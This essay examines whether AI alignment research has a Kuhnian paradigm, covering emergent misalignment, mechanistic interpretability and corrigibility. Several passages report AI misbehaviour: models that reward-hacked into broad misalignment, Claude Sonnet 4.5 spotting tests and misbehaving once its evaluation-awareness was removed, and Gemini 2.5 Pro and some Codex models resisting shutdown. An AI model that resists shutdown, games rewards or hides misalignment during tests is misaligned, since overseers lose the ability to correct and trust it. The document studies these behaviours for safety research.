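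An exchange below the list also fits Kuhn's account. A reader had trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same dataset, asked each question five times, and found no misaligned answers. The reply was that five might be too few, since only about 5 per cent of the answers from Qwen-Coder, one of the original models, were misaligned, and that another form of the questions gave stronger results. The reply was reasonable, because at a rate of 5 per cent, five answers to a question would all look aligned about 77 per cent of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), and even forty would all look aligned about one time in eight. Kuhn said that when a result in normal science falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually question the researcher's technique first, as happened here.

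The same flexibility makes the effect hard to refute. The list warns that two models trained identically except for the random seed can differ a lot, that one model answers the same question differently each time, and that tiny changes in wording can have a large impact. It recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup. But without an agreed number of models to train and answers to sample, a researcher who finds nothing cannot easily tell when to stop looking.

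Not every entry is a puzzle. One is the question of how and why emergent misalignment happens, which is labelled "very general". Another is whether a misaligned model is only playing a cartoon villain or would also do bad things when it can act on its own. A researcher can partly test this by giving the model tools and tasks, but someone would also have to decide what distinguishes playing a villain from being one, so the entry is partly a formulation problem.

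### What became of the entries

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, counts 17 papers on emergent misalignment in the year to November 2025. The count is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each research area, and it measures activity better than progress. Comparing the papers with the list is more useful.

Several entries have received fairly clear answers. Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, reproduced the effect in smaller open models and also obtained it using dangerous medical advice instead of code. They did this as the final project of a training course, as one would expect if the original experiment had become an exemplar. The original team had found no effect from examples in a prompt, but had not looked very hard. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*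 (2026) cites a later paper that did find the effect from such examples. It also cites papers on another item on the list, models that reason before they answer.

Another item on the list was to find a realistic setting, such as reinforcement learning in an environment where a model can earn rewards by cheating. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that models that learned to cheat on rewards in environments used for production models generalised to egregious misalignment. He calls misaligned personas the main "inner alignment" problem that developers have had to deal with in practice so far. (Inner alignment concerns whether the goals a model acquires match the ones its developers trained it for.) Because the original dataset was artificial, this result did more than most follow-ups to show that the puzzle matters outside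 the laboratory.

Another entry asked whether models have a general internal representation of misaligned behaviour. To test this, researchers used a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction, so that for an input $x$ the layer computes

$$(W + BA)\,x,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. If the rank $r$ is 1, the correction can only push the layer's output along a single direction. Nine corrections of this kind were enough to misalign a 14-billion-parameter model while it stayed coherent more than 99 per cent of the time, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey. The researchers then extracted a "misalignment direction" from the difference between average internal activations,

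$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{a}_{\text{aligned}}.$$

Adding the direction $v$ to the ordinary chat model's activations made as many as 50 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing that direction from the misaligned model eliminated the misbehaviour.

One reader of the list had more or less proposed this experiment. His thesis was that fine-tuning can more easily make a model relearn "do bad things" than teach it one particular bad thing. He planned to reduce the rank to 1 and still get broad misalignment, which he thought would prove the thesis. That result does support it, but he had also predicted that a higher rank would let a model learn the narrow habit, and the rank-1 result does not test that. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) ask why models generalise so broadly. Their short answer is that broad misalignment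 is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. They still say that researchers do not understand language models well enough to know how fine-tuning will affect them.

By April 2026, researchers were also using emergent misalignment as a tool in other experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used it to produce a misaligned model for testing steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The model was Llama-3.3-70B. Readers of the list had found almost no misalignment in that model after fine-tuning it on the insecure code. One of them got a single alarming answer, repeated the question a thousand times, and saw nothing else as bad. In the paper, fine-tuning on risky financial data instead raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

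Two versions of steering towards honesty then lowered that rate to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. On a separate honesty test, the original model had scored 56.3 per cent and the misaligned model 46.2, while the two steered versions scored 79.4 and 74.6. The steered versions were more honest than the original by this measure, yet still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. This matters for anyone writing an entry about "making models aligned", because whether a solution had worked would depend on which test was used.

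Researchers have also begun to doubt the original measure of emergent misalignment. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, yongzx points out that Betley and colleagues used only 56 open-ended questions in their main evaluation, and that a later OpenAI study used 44. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that appeared to become misaligned after training on several harmless datasets. When the researchers read the model's answers, they found that the usual method had counted several kinds of response that were not "emergent". They concluded that the method overestimates the effect, though not by enough to invalidate their results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has since proposed a benchmark that breaks the measure into parts.

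Mature sciences also improve their instruments, so improving them is not by itself a sign of immaturity. But the physicists Kuhn describes accepted a number as a wavelength only after someone had connected it to optical theory. Researchers on emergent misalignment can compare two models' scores, and even change the scores by intervening inside a model, without a comparable theory of what misalignment is. Most of the evidence favours the view that researchers in this sub-field are doing normal science. That evidence is weaker for alignment as a whole, because success on present models may not carry over to far more capable ones.

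### Who is working on superintelligent alignment

This doubt led to a public argument in June 2026. In the LessWrong post *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) wrote that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. The exceptions they knew of were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical research bet by its founder, Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. They described much of the rest of AI safety as indirect, including work on capability tests, policy, and methods for controlling models that may be misaligned. They thought that work on understanding misalignment should perhaps count partly as alignment work.

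Nguyen and Barnett later changed the title to say that almost nobody works *directly* on superintelligent alignment, because they thought the original was needlessly provocative. They said they did not mean to criticise anyone, did not work on alignment themselves, and were not confident about where to draw the line. They mainly wanted to correct newcomers who assume that most of the safety community is trying to solve this problem directly.

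Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people were doing what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on how to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to judge, on how honesty and reward hacking generalise, on interpretability, and on provoking bad behaviour in order to study it. He thought many of the techniques and lessons from this work would remain important as systems become more powerful. He said that if someone asked him for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. The emergent misalignment experiments use such models, so by his definition the people who took up that list were working on alignment.

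Neither number comes from a survey, and most of the gap comes from definitions. One commenter on *PSA* distinguished methods that should work at any level of capability from methods that only have to work on the first superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and could be enough if those first systems had time to work out how to align their successors. The same commenter found it odd that Nguyen and Barnett counted DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, but left out similar work. The commenter saw no obvious reason for this, since debate clearly doesn't scale without limit either.

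There is also disagreement about evidence. A commenter who partly shared Nguyen and Barnett's outlook guessed that it rests on the belief that methods that work on current systems reveal little about superintelligent ones. On this view, people who try to improve current systems will also gravitate towards whatever is easiest now, which often works only because the models are weak. For emergent misalignment, the worry would be that people can find the misalignment direction, or even notice the misbehaviour, only because today's misaligned models don't try to hide it.

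Christiano's position depends on a different expectation. He said that people increasingly hope to align slightly superhuman systems and then go on "building the plane as we fly it". This requires methods to fail gradually enough for researchers to notice and repair them, and each generation of systems to last long enough for the repairs to be made. He saw a real chance that incremental methods would break down during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, or would never work very well. He also thought that machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue foundational work, and that ARC was doing some of the most promising work of this kind, but he objected to the inference that incremental work doesn't help.

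The two sides could therefore agree on every result about emergent misalignment and still disagree about how many people work on alignment. To settle this, they would need to know whether results carry over from one generation of models to a noticeably stronger one, and how fast new generations will arrive. Researchers can study the first question now by developing a method on an older model and testing it unchanged on newer ones. A list of open problems could include this test. The result would give some evidence about the next step up in capability, and progressively less about systems many steps away.

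Another participant thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the way developers now build AI. Five years earlier, the participant said, people had assumed that AGI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, which would also show how to steer it. Developers instead got very far with computing power, data and trial and error, so good alignment research now addresses narrow questions, such as whether people can tell from a model's written reasoning that it is going wrong. Christiano disagreed with part of this history. He had argued ten years earlier that people might build AGI without new ideas about how intelligence works, and that alignment research should concentrate on that case. He said ARC's theory is also meant for language models, but has a different balance of risk and reward.

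### What the shared tests decide

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist and committed empiricist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, reported in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. He based this on several shared measures, including how well models comply with the written specification of their behaviour. He thought progress was still too slow, because more capable models also take on work where mistakes matter more. Developers had not fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking or vulnerability to deliberate attack, and they were far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. Barak drew the graphs from intuition, so they record an informed opinion and can't show how large the gap is between current alignment and what is needed.

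Barak wanted productive ways to use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and the following of intentions over many rounds of experiment. He did not think that alignment was missing one clever idea. He also wanted researchers to look beyond a single model in an isolated conversation and study systems of vast numbers of agents. Little of this programme requires a new definition of agency, and much of it could be added as it stands to a list like the one for emergent misalignment.

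But it depends on models rarely scheming. Barak thought that perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far was that developers could still improve alignment after people could no longer reliably supervise models themselves. Developers can do this because they see little scheming or collusion, and so can use models to monitor other models. If models began to scheme, he wrote, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand their own situation quite well. Every score that developers now compare would then be in doubt, including those used to check whether a remedy had worked.

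Test results can still determine important decisions. Suppose a company is about to release a model, but in internal tests the model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If the company held the model back despite a strong commercial reason to release it, the tests would have more authority than they could have if everyone regarded their meaning as an open question.

That would be one company's decision about its own product, though, and little evidence of whether other researchers share the standard. Developers also wouldn't learn from a failed test why the model exceeded its authority or how to build one that won't. A failure would at least show that the model can overstep, but a pass would settle even less, since the model may have behaved because it is aligned, because the test missed the relevant situations, or because it recognised the test. People who disagree about superintelligence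 can therefore agree to hold back a model that fails while still disagreeing about what a pass means.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar boundary in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He is most optimistic about handing AI systems the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, and hopes that doing a great deal of the checkable research will help people automate the conceptual research safely. Research on emergent misalignment is mostly checkable, but whether its lessons apply to superintelligence is at least partly a conceptual question. Barak is less willing to leave the rest to automation. He expects AI to help with the experiments, but points out that companies will meanwhile keep deploying it in higher-stakes settings.

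### Alignment as engineering

Staying within an authorised scope is the kind of condition an engineer would put in a specification. Some people think alignment in general should be treated as engineering of this sort, and that arguing over whether it has a paradigm is mostly a distraction. Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, where researchers may disagree even about what counts as an explanation. Alignment aims to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. On this view, researchers agree fairly well on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, so the Apollo programme is a better model than physics before Newton.

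Kuhn supported his scheme with case studies, and its critics want someone to define "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test the scheme on the decades since. They also expect theories of AI agents to resemble biology more than physics. Physicists could often find a concept, such as temperature, that made the laws simple. Biologists may understand a system well enough to discuss it without confusion and still need years to find the mechanisms that would let them change it. If agents are like that, most of the work will come after the conceptual confusion is resolved.

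Commenters on *PSA* pointed out that Nicolas Appert invented canning about fifty years before germ theory explained why it worked, that steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics, and that armies used rockets long before anyone had a theory of spaceflight. One commenter claimed that since the eighteenth century every new science has grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with the abstract theory usually coming much later. Others objected that Einstein developed general relativity largely from principles, and the commenter accepted this as an exception. The examples still show that useful engineering can come before a mature science.

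A list written on this view would resemble a list of requirements. Each entry would name a property, the conditions under which it must hold, how much failure is tolerable, and how to check it. For emergent misalignment, an entry might require that a model fine-tuned on any of a given set of narrow datasets give misaligned answers to fewer than, say, one in ten thousand unrelated questions, across several random seeds and forms of question. A developer could meet this requirement by filtering the data without learning why the effect occurs, and explaining the effect would not by itself meet it.

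The apparent agreement about ends is the weakest part of the argument, because it lasts only while the end is stated vaguely. Nguyen and Barnett's phrase about sharing human values or following human instructions joins two goals, and a system could meet one without the other. One commenter imagined a system that wants to fill the world with paperclips but will never act on it. Such a system might meet a specification that only concerns behaviour, which the commenter thought was all ARC's methods aimed for, but it would plainly not share human values. Someone has to choose between these goals before writing the requirement, and researchers have not agreed on which.

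Verification is a bigger difficulty. Trial and error worked for canning and explosives because the errors did limited damage; one commenter noted that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people. Engineers cannot refine a superintelligent system in the same way if its first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Another commenter asked what people could still build if experiments became arbitrarily expensive. He thought they could still have made the atomic bomb, at perhaps ten to a hundred times the cost, because they had a theory to work from, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without one. On this argument, theory improves the chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

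The early work on nuclear reactors shows what kind of theory an engineer needs. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and if $k$ is the average number of new neutrons per old one, then after $n$ generations

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n.$$

Physicists could not calculate $k$ from first principles, partly because it depended on trace impurities in the materials, so they had to build experimental piles and measure it. But as a participant in the thread pointed out, they knew before any pile became self-sustaining that the reaction would grow exponentially once $k$ exceeded 1. They could write a safety requirement for a machine nobody had yet run and check it with experiments that stayed below the dangerous value. Current tests of AI systems produce many numbers, including rates of misaligned answers and honesty scores. Nobody has shown that any of them is the equivalent of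 $k$ for a superintelligent system, so a safety requirement for such a system would still have to begin with a formulation problem.

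## Checking one research area at a time: mechanistic interpretability

It makes more sense to ask whether each research area in alignment has a paradigm than to ask this of the whole field. Alignment contains many groups of the size Kuhn had in mind when he wrote about paradigms. A single verdict would also mislead anyone writing a list of open problems, because emergent misalignment and the safety of superintelligent systems need very different entries.

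### Four questions

Kuhn's account of puzzles and exemplars suggests four questions to ask about an area:

- Do rival groups accept the same statement of the problem?
- Do they agree on what would solve it?
- Is there reason to think that a solution exists?
- Is there an exemplar that newcomers can imitate?

Kuhn did not write a checklist for judging young fields. This report introduces the test, so its questions are only as sound as the reasons for them. Groups that state a problem differently can each solve their own version without solving the other's, as Wentworth and MIRI might have done with tiling agents. Groups that agree on the statement may still accept different solutions. If nobody has reason to think that a problem can be solved, failure to solve it reveals little about the researcher or the method. Newcomers without an exemplar are like Kuhn's physics students, who understand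 the chapter but can't do the exercises.

Research on emergent misalignment mostly passes, although people now argue about how to measure the effect. Corrigibility fails at the outset because researchers haven't agreed on how to state the problem. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, is harder to judge. It is convenient to examine, though, because researchers have argued directly about whether it has a paradigm.

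### A borrowed paradigm

Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability was never pre-paradigmatic, though people often call it that. In his view, the area inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units.

The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that they can spread one representation over many neurons, and that they can add several representations together in the same neurons. The methods are also similar. To find out what an artificial neuron does, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. They switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling part of a brain. Some results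 are similar too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, and interpretability researchers later reported a "Donald Trump" one. Sharkey did not consider this inheritance fortunate, because computational neuroscience has made rather slow progress on brains.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguished two "waves", each with its own smaller set of concepts and standards. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mainly studied individual neurons, largely in image classifiers. Some people doubted that networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution in itself. But researchers also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so describing neurons one at a time would not explain the network. Neuroscientists had observed similar neurons since perhaps 1998, and Sharkey thought it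 curious that interpretability researchers had not borrowed this idea along with the others.

The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if features correspond to overlapping directions in the space of activations. Researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists already used, to find these directions. Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in the network. The method looks for a large set of directions $d_i$ of length 1, and for amounts $z_i \ge 0$, nearly all of them zero on any one input, so that

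$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

A typical version minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where the first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second favours a sparse one. Researchers call the learned units latents and try to work out what each stands for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns both the directions and the amounts.

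Some of the resulting difficulties were ordinary puzzles. For example, the method systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present, which researchers call shrinkage. If $x$ consists of exactly $a$ units of one direction, the method gives $z=a-\lambda/2$ instead of $a$, because that value minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. Researchers could see what was wrong and what a remedy had to do, and several groups soon proposed remedies.

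Other anomalies on Sharkey's list are harder to resolve. There is no satisfactory definition of a feature, and he suspected that many of the area's other conceptual problems follow from this. Researchers don't know in general where a feature with several dimensions begins and ends, or why features have the geometric arrangement they do. A small dictionary misses some features, while a larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones. Researchers also don't know what it means for a representation to span several layers, and the existing partial answers contradict one another.

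Feature absorption shows why better engineering may not be enough. A latent for a general property sometimes fails to activate on an input that has the property, because a more specific latent activates instead. Suppose a network uses two perpendicular directions for "begins with S" and "is the word *short*", and both are present in equal strength. Two separate latents with $z_1=z_2=1$ describe this with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent pointing halfway between them needs only $z=\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. The objective therefore favours a dictionary whose "begins with S" latent misses a word that begins with S. This is good evidence that sparsity is not quite what researchers want, but it doesn't show what they should optimise instead.

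Attempts to use these latents for practical tasks have also had mixed results. By mid-2025 Sharkey felt that a crisis in Kuhn's sense had begun, though he acknowledged that researchers were still doing good second-wave work. His own candidate for a way out was parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, researchers look for components $P_c$ such that

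$$\theta = \sum_c P_c ,$$

where each component is simple and the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. The components are the network's mechanisms, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. That at least supplies a definition. Sharkey said clearly that it was not yet a third wave, because the methods were neither scalable nor robust enough to show that they resolve the anomalies in practice.

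In a comment on the post, Adam Shai thought the proposal sounded much like the existing approach with parameters in place of activations. Sharkey had argued that there can be no missing mechanisms, because the components must add up to the original network. Another reader asked what happens if researchers can explain many small components but not a big remaining one. The components would still add up to the network, but a large part of it would be unexplained.

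### What the label changes

Sharkey said that his history also depends on which parent field one chooses. He thought mechanistic interpretability "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic" if it is seen as a branch of machine learning, because its practitioners are still trying to establish an agreed set of facts and practices within that community. A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that the borrowed ideas belonged to neuroscience. The commenter argued that many date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience and AI overlapped more, and that scientists in every field increase or decrease things to see what happens. Another commenter objected that Sharkey had left out most earlier research on explainable machine learning, which had already run into some of the same failures.

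Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, cared less about the history and asked what word people should use for an area with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. A commenter suggested saying that the area "lacks good paradigms". Benson-Tilsen agreed that this meant the same thing, but he wanted a word and offered "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". He thought that such areas form a real category, with consequences for how people should do research and build a community in them. The commenter was not convinced that there was a natural category that the plain phrase failed to capture.

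Shai asked what the median researcher should do differently if the area is pre-paradigmatic rather than stuck with a poor paradigm. Sharkey answered, "I'm not actually sure if this is very action-relevant." He thought knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

Benson-Tilsen's formulation is the most useful part of this exchange for someone writing a list, because "good" and "relevant" are things they can check. The label shows very little about how well defined a particular problem is. Shrinkage was a puzzle, while the definition of a feature still lacks an agreed statement, even though both belong to the same area and the same wave.

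### What the area's own list asks for

Interpretability researchers have published a long list of this kind, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organisations. It first appeared in January 2025, a few months before Sharkey's post, and attributes some of the area's difficulties to a lack of paradigmatic clarity. This is compatible with his later view, since a paradigm in crisis can also be unclear.

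The table sorts ten of its entries. An entry counts as a puzzle if researchers could use existing tests to tell whether someone had made progress on it, and as a formulation problem if they first have to say more precisely what they want.

| Open problem | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions of activations are too inaccurate | Puzzle | Researchers can measure the error and compare methods |
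| Dictionary learning is expensive on large models | Puzzle | Cost is easy to measure |
| Methods do not carry over easily to other architectures | Puzzle | Researchers can repeat the usual tests on a new architecture |
| Latents may lack the concepts a practical task needs | Puzzle | The task provides the test |
| The method assumes that networks represent features linearly | Formulation | A fair test needs a definition of "feature" that does not assume this |
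| The geometry of features remains unexplained | Formulation | Nobody has settled what the explanation must cover |
| Sparsity may be a poor substitute for interpretability | Formulation | Someone has to say what to optimise instead |
| Dictionaries leave mechanisms undescribed | Formulation | Researchers lack an agreed definition of a single mechanism |
| Decomposition lacks theoretical foundations | Formulation | The theory would have to state what a correct decomposition is |
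| The area has no agreed model organism | Neither | Researchers have to coordinate on a choice |

That makes four puzzles, five formulation problems and one entry that is neither. (A "model organism" here is a standard network that everyone studies, as biologists study fruit flies, not a deliberately misaligned model.) The count depends on judgement, since someone who accepts the usual operational definitions for testing the linear assumption would get five puzzles and four formulation problems. Most of the sample comes from the part of the review about breaking networks into components, so the proportions may differ for the review's entries on circuits and applications.

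Even so, these researchers could agree to put all ten items on one list, which suggests that they recognise a common set of difficulties, though not necessarily that they accept the same statement of the problem. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability": research that finds causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, the work of one particular community, and all interpretability research on AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah coined it in 2020 for work on image models, mainly to distinguish that work from methods that highlight important pixels. His colleagues and followers then moved to language models, where another community had been doing similar work for years without using the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newcomers often reinvented that community's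 methods and repeated its debates. The two communities therefore probably share more of a problem than their separate literatures suggest.

The definitions do matter when someone has to decide whether a problem is solved. One of the area's best-known results explains how a language model can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". Researchers call these induction heads, and they are about as good an exemplar as the area has. The result is a solution under one definition, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some researchers now want the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard it is only part of a solution, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises that the sequence repeats and how it gets from attending to "B"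 to predicting it.

Exemplars like this one are also mostly small. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. These successes are good reason to expect a solution to the next narrow task, but much weaker reason to expect one for a whole frontier model. Some sceptics hold that faithful explanations become more complex as models do, until they are useless to people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This shows that researchers have unusually good access to the networks, but not that a short explanation exists. Anyone with the weights already has a complete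 description of the network, and the sceptics doubt that a much shorter one would be accurate.

### What would count as success

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind, a leading group in the field, had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They argued that researchers should instead start with a goal that bears directly on making AGI go well, which they called a North Star, and then find a proxy task that can be tested on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would really convince researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

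Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations for awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it, which did not require reverse-engineering the model. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

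The team also drew on its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had measured progress by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. This tradeoff improved, but the researchers could not say what level of error they needed, or what a lower but still substantial error meant. The table's entry on inaccurate reconstructions is therefore a puzzle with no criterion for when it is solved. The researchers learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

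A second case shows how far this standard is from the old one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, and they stopped there. For their purpose the problem was solved. Someone who wanted to know which computations produced the behaviour would say that they had not started. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the result doesn't cover every model.)

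Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, and measures progress by finding increasingly simple circuits that rigorously match what the network does. Nanda and colleagues said that more researchers should move towards pragmatism, but not that this ambitious work should end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the area, goes further and describes six research orientations, none of them preferable for every purpose.

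Critics of the pragmatic proposal mostly accept that practical tests are useful but dispute what passing one proves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the argument most precisely. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. The Sonnet result is an example. Perhaps the model was misaligned and hid this during tests, and removing its awareness of being tested exposed the misalignment. Or perhaps the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, and subtracting it created the behaviour. Either could explain the rise from 0 to 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues mention the second possibility and doubt that it happened, but excluding it requires evidence about the model's internals,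 which the rate on the proxy task cannot provide.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the worry that a group trying both to learn how a model works and to change a chosen measurement will end up doing only the second. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that never look inside the model, and under the pragmatic standard the two compete. The essay predicts that work that produces understanding but does worse on the measurement will then disappear. Its example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The technique's developers admit that the description may include things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement. The technique could score well on a safety task while giving a false account of the model. The prediction about incentives is reasonable, but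 one example can't show that groups usually favor the measurement over understanding. Nanda and colleagues also allow proxy tasks that test understanding directly. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it.

They also warned that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continually asking how the proxy and the real goal might diverge. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, objects that this gives researchers no way to notice that the two have already diverged.

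One reader welcomed the pragmatic proposal as a sign of maturity and quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". But the remark is evidence against that view, because it describes practitioners who already agree on which problems are acute, and these researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness in one model is the problem or a distraction from it. Another commenter thought that such pragmatism steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. Nanda and colleagues replied to a similar objection that it might well be right, and that some of the field should pursue basic science.

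The evidence that mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm is therefore mixed. Researchers share recognised difficulties and some good small exemplars, and they have reason to expect more successes of the same size. They do not agree on what would solve the main problem, and they have little assurance that anyone can solve its ambitious form. This is close to what Masterman called multiple-paradigm science. A list of open problems can present reducing the compute needed for dictionary learning as a puzzle, but it cannot yet present "understand what the model is doing" that way.

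### Dividing the problem

If parts of an area can pass the test while the whole fails, researchers could try to divide alignment so that as many parts as possible pass. One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends this. It argues that people can work in parallel, as mathematicians and open-source programmers do, only when they agree on what the problem is, so splitting alignment into parts with established paradigms would be worthwhile even if each part became harder.

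The proposal has two parts. The first is purely mathematical. Let $f$ be a function, definable in arithmetic, that gives every string of text a score between 0 and 1. The task is to find an efficient algorithm $A$ that takes $f$ and produces a string that we expect to score at least as well as anything a person or organisation could produce while trying to maximise $f$. If $h$ is the best human attempt, then roughly

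$$\mathbb{E}[f(A(f))] \ge \mathbb{E}[f(h)] .$$

The second part is to express human values, or an indirect description of them, as such a function. Developers would then give that function to the algorithm and ask for a plan. Since a person could always write "do nothing", the plan should be no worse than doing nothing, in expectation and according to $f$.

Much of the first part would fit a list like Hilbert's, because it is stated fairly exactly and computer scientists already know how to work on optimisation. Only the reference to people is still vague, and the proposer hoped to replace it with something mathematical, such as any circuit up to a certain size. The proposer thought the first part might even be the harder half.

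But the split leaves out embedded agency, the problem that an AI system is part of the world it reasons about and can affect that world in ways its designers did not intend. The proposer acknowledged that the algorithm's output could have arbitrarily bad effects on the people who read it. Soares had suspected that some of the hardest questions arise only when a system reasons about the real world rather than a Go board. A function that scores plans by their real consequences would bring those questions back, and the guarantee about doing nothing would be only as good as the function. The second part therefore contains most of what people were confused about. The proposer conceded that this part was not particularly paradigmatic, but hoped that existing approaches had nearly completed it.

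The choice of where to divide the problem also wasn't based on a paradigm. The proposer said that the choice has to rely on intuition, and that people who accept it can then cooperate much more easily. Researchers who don't accept it could agree that someone had solved the mathematical half and still deny that this was progress on alignment.

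## Writing entries when the concepts are still missing

Much of alignment, like the half of that proposal about human values, cannot yet be stated as a mathematical task. A list can still include such problems if each entry sets the task of finding a formulation and gives readers a way to judge one. The entry should describe the informal worry, so that readers can tell whether a proposed definition addresses it, and give cases that any definition must get right. It should record which formulations people have tried and why each failed, so that newcomers don't keep reinventing them. It should also describe what would count as partial progress, because a formulation problem can stay open for decades.

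Corrigibility is a good problem to practise on because researchers have been restating it for more than ten years and have documented their failures unusually well.

### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues worry about agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Such an agent usually scores higher by its current function if it keeps maximising that function, so it has a reason to stop people from changing it or turning it off. This is true even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different function, because it maximises the one it has. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds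 new systems.

Soares and colleagues rejected two quick fixes. One is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. Suppose the agent must maximise people's inner satisfaction, and the programmers expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The other fix is to penalise deception, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" misses.

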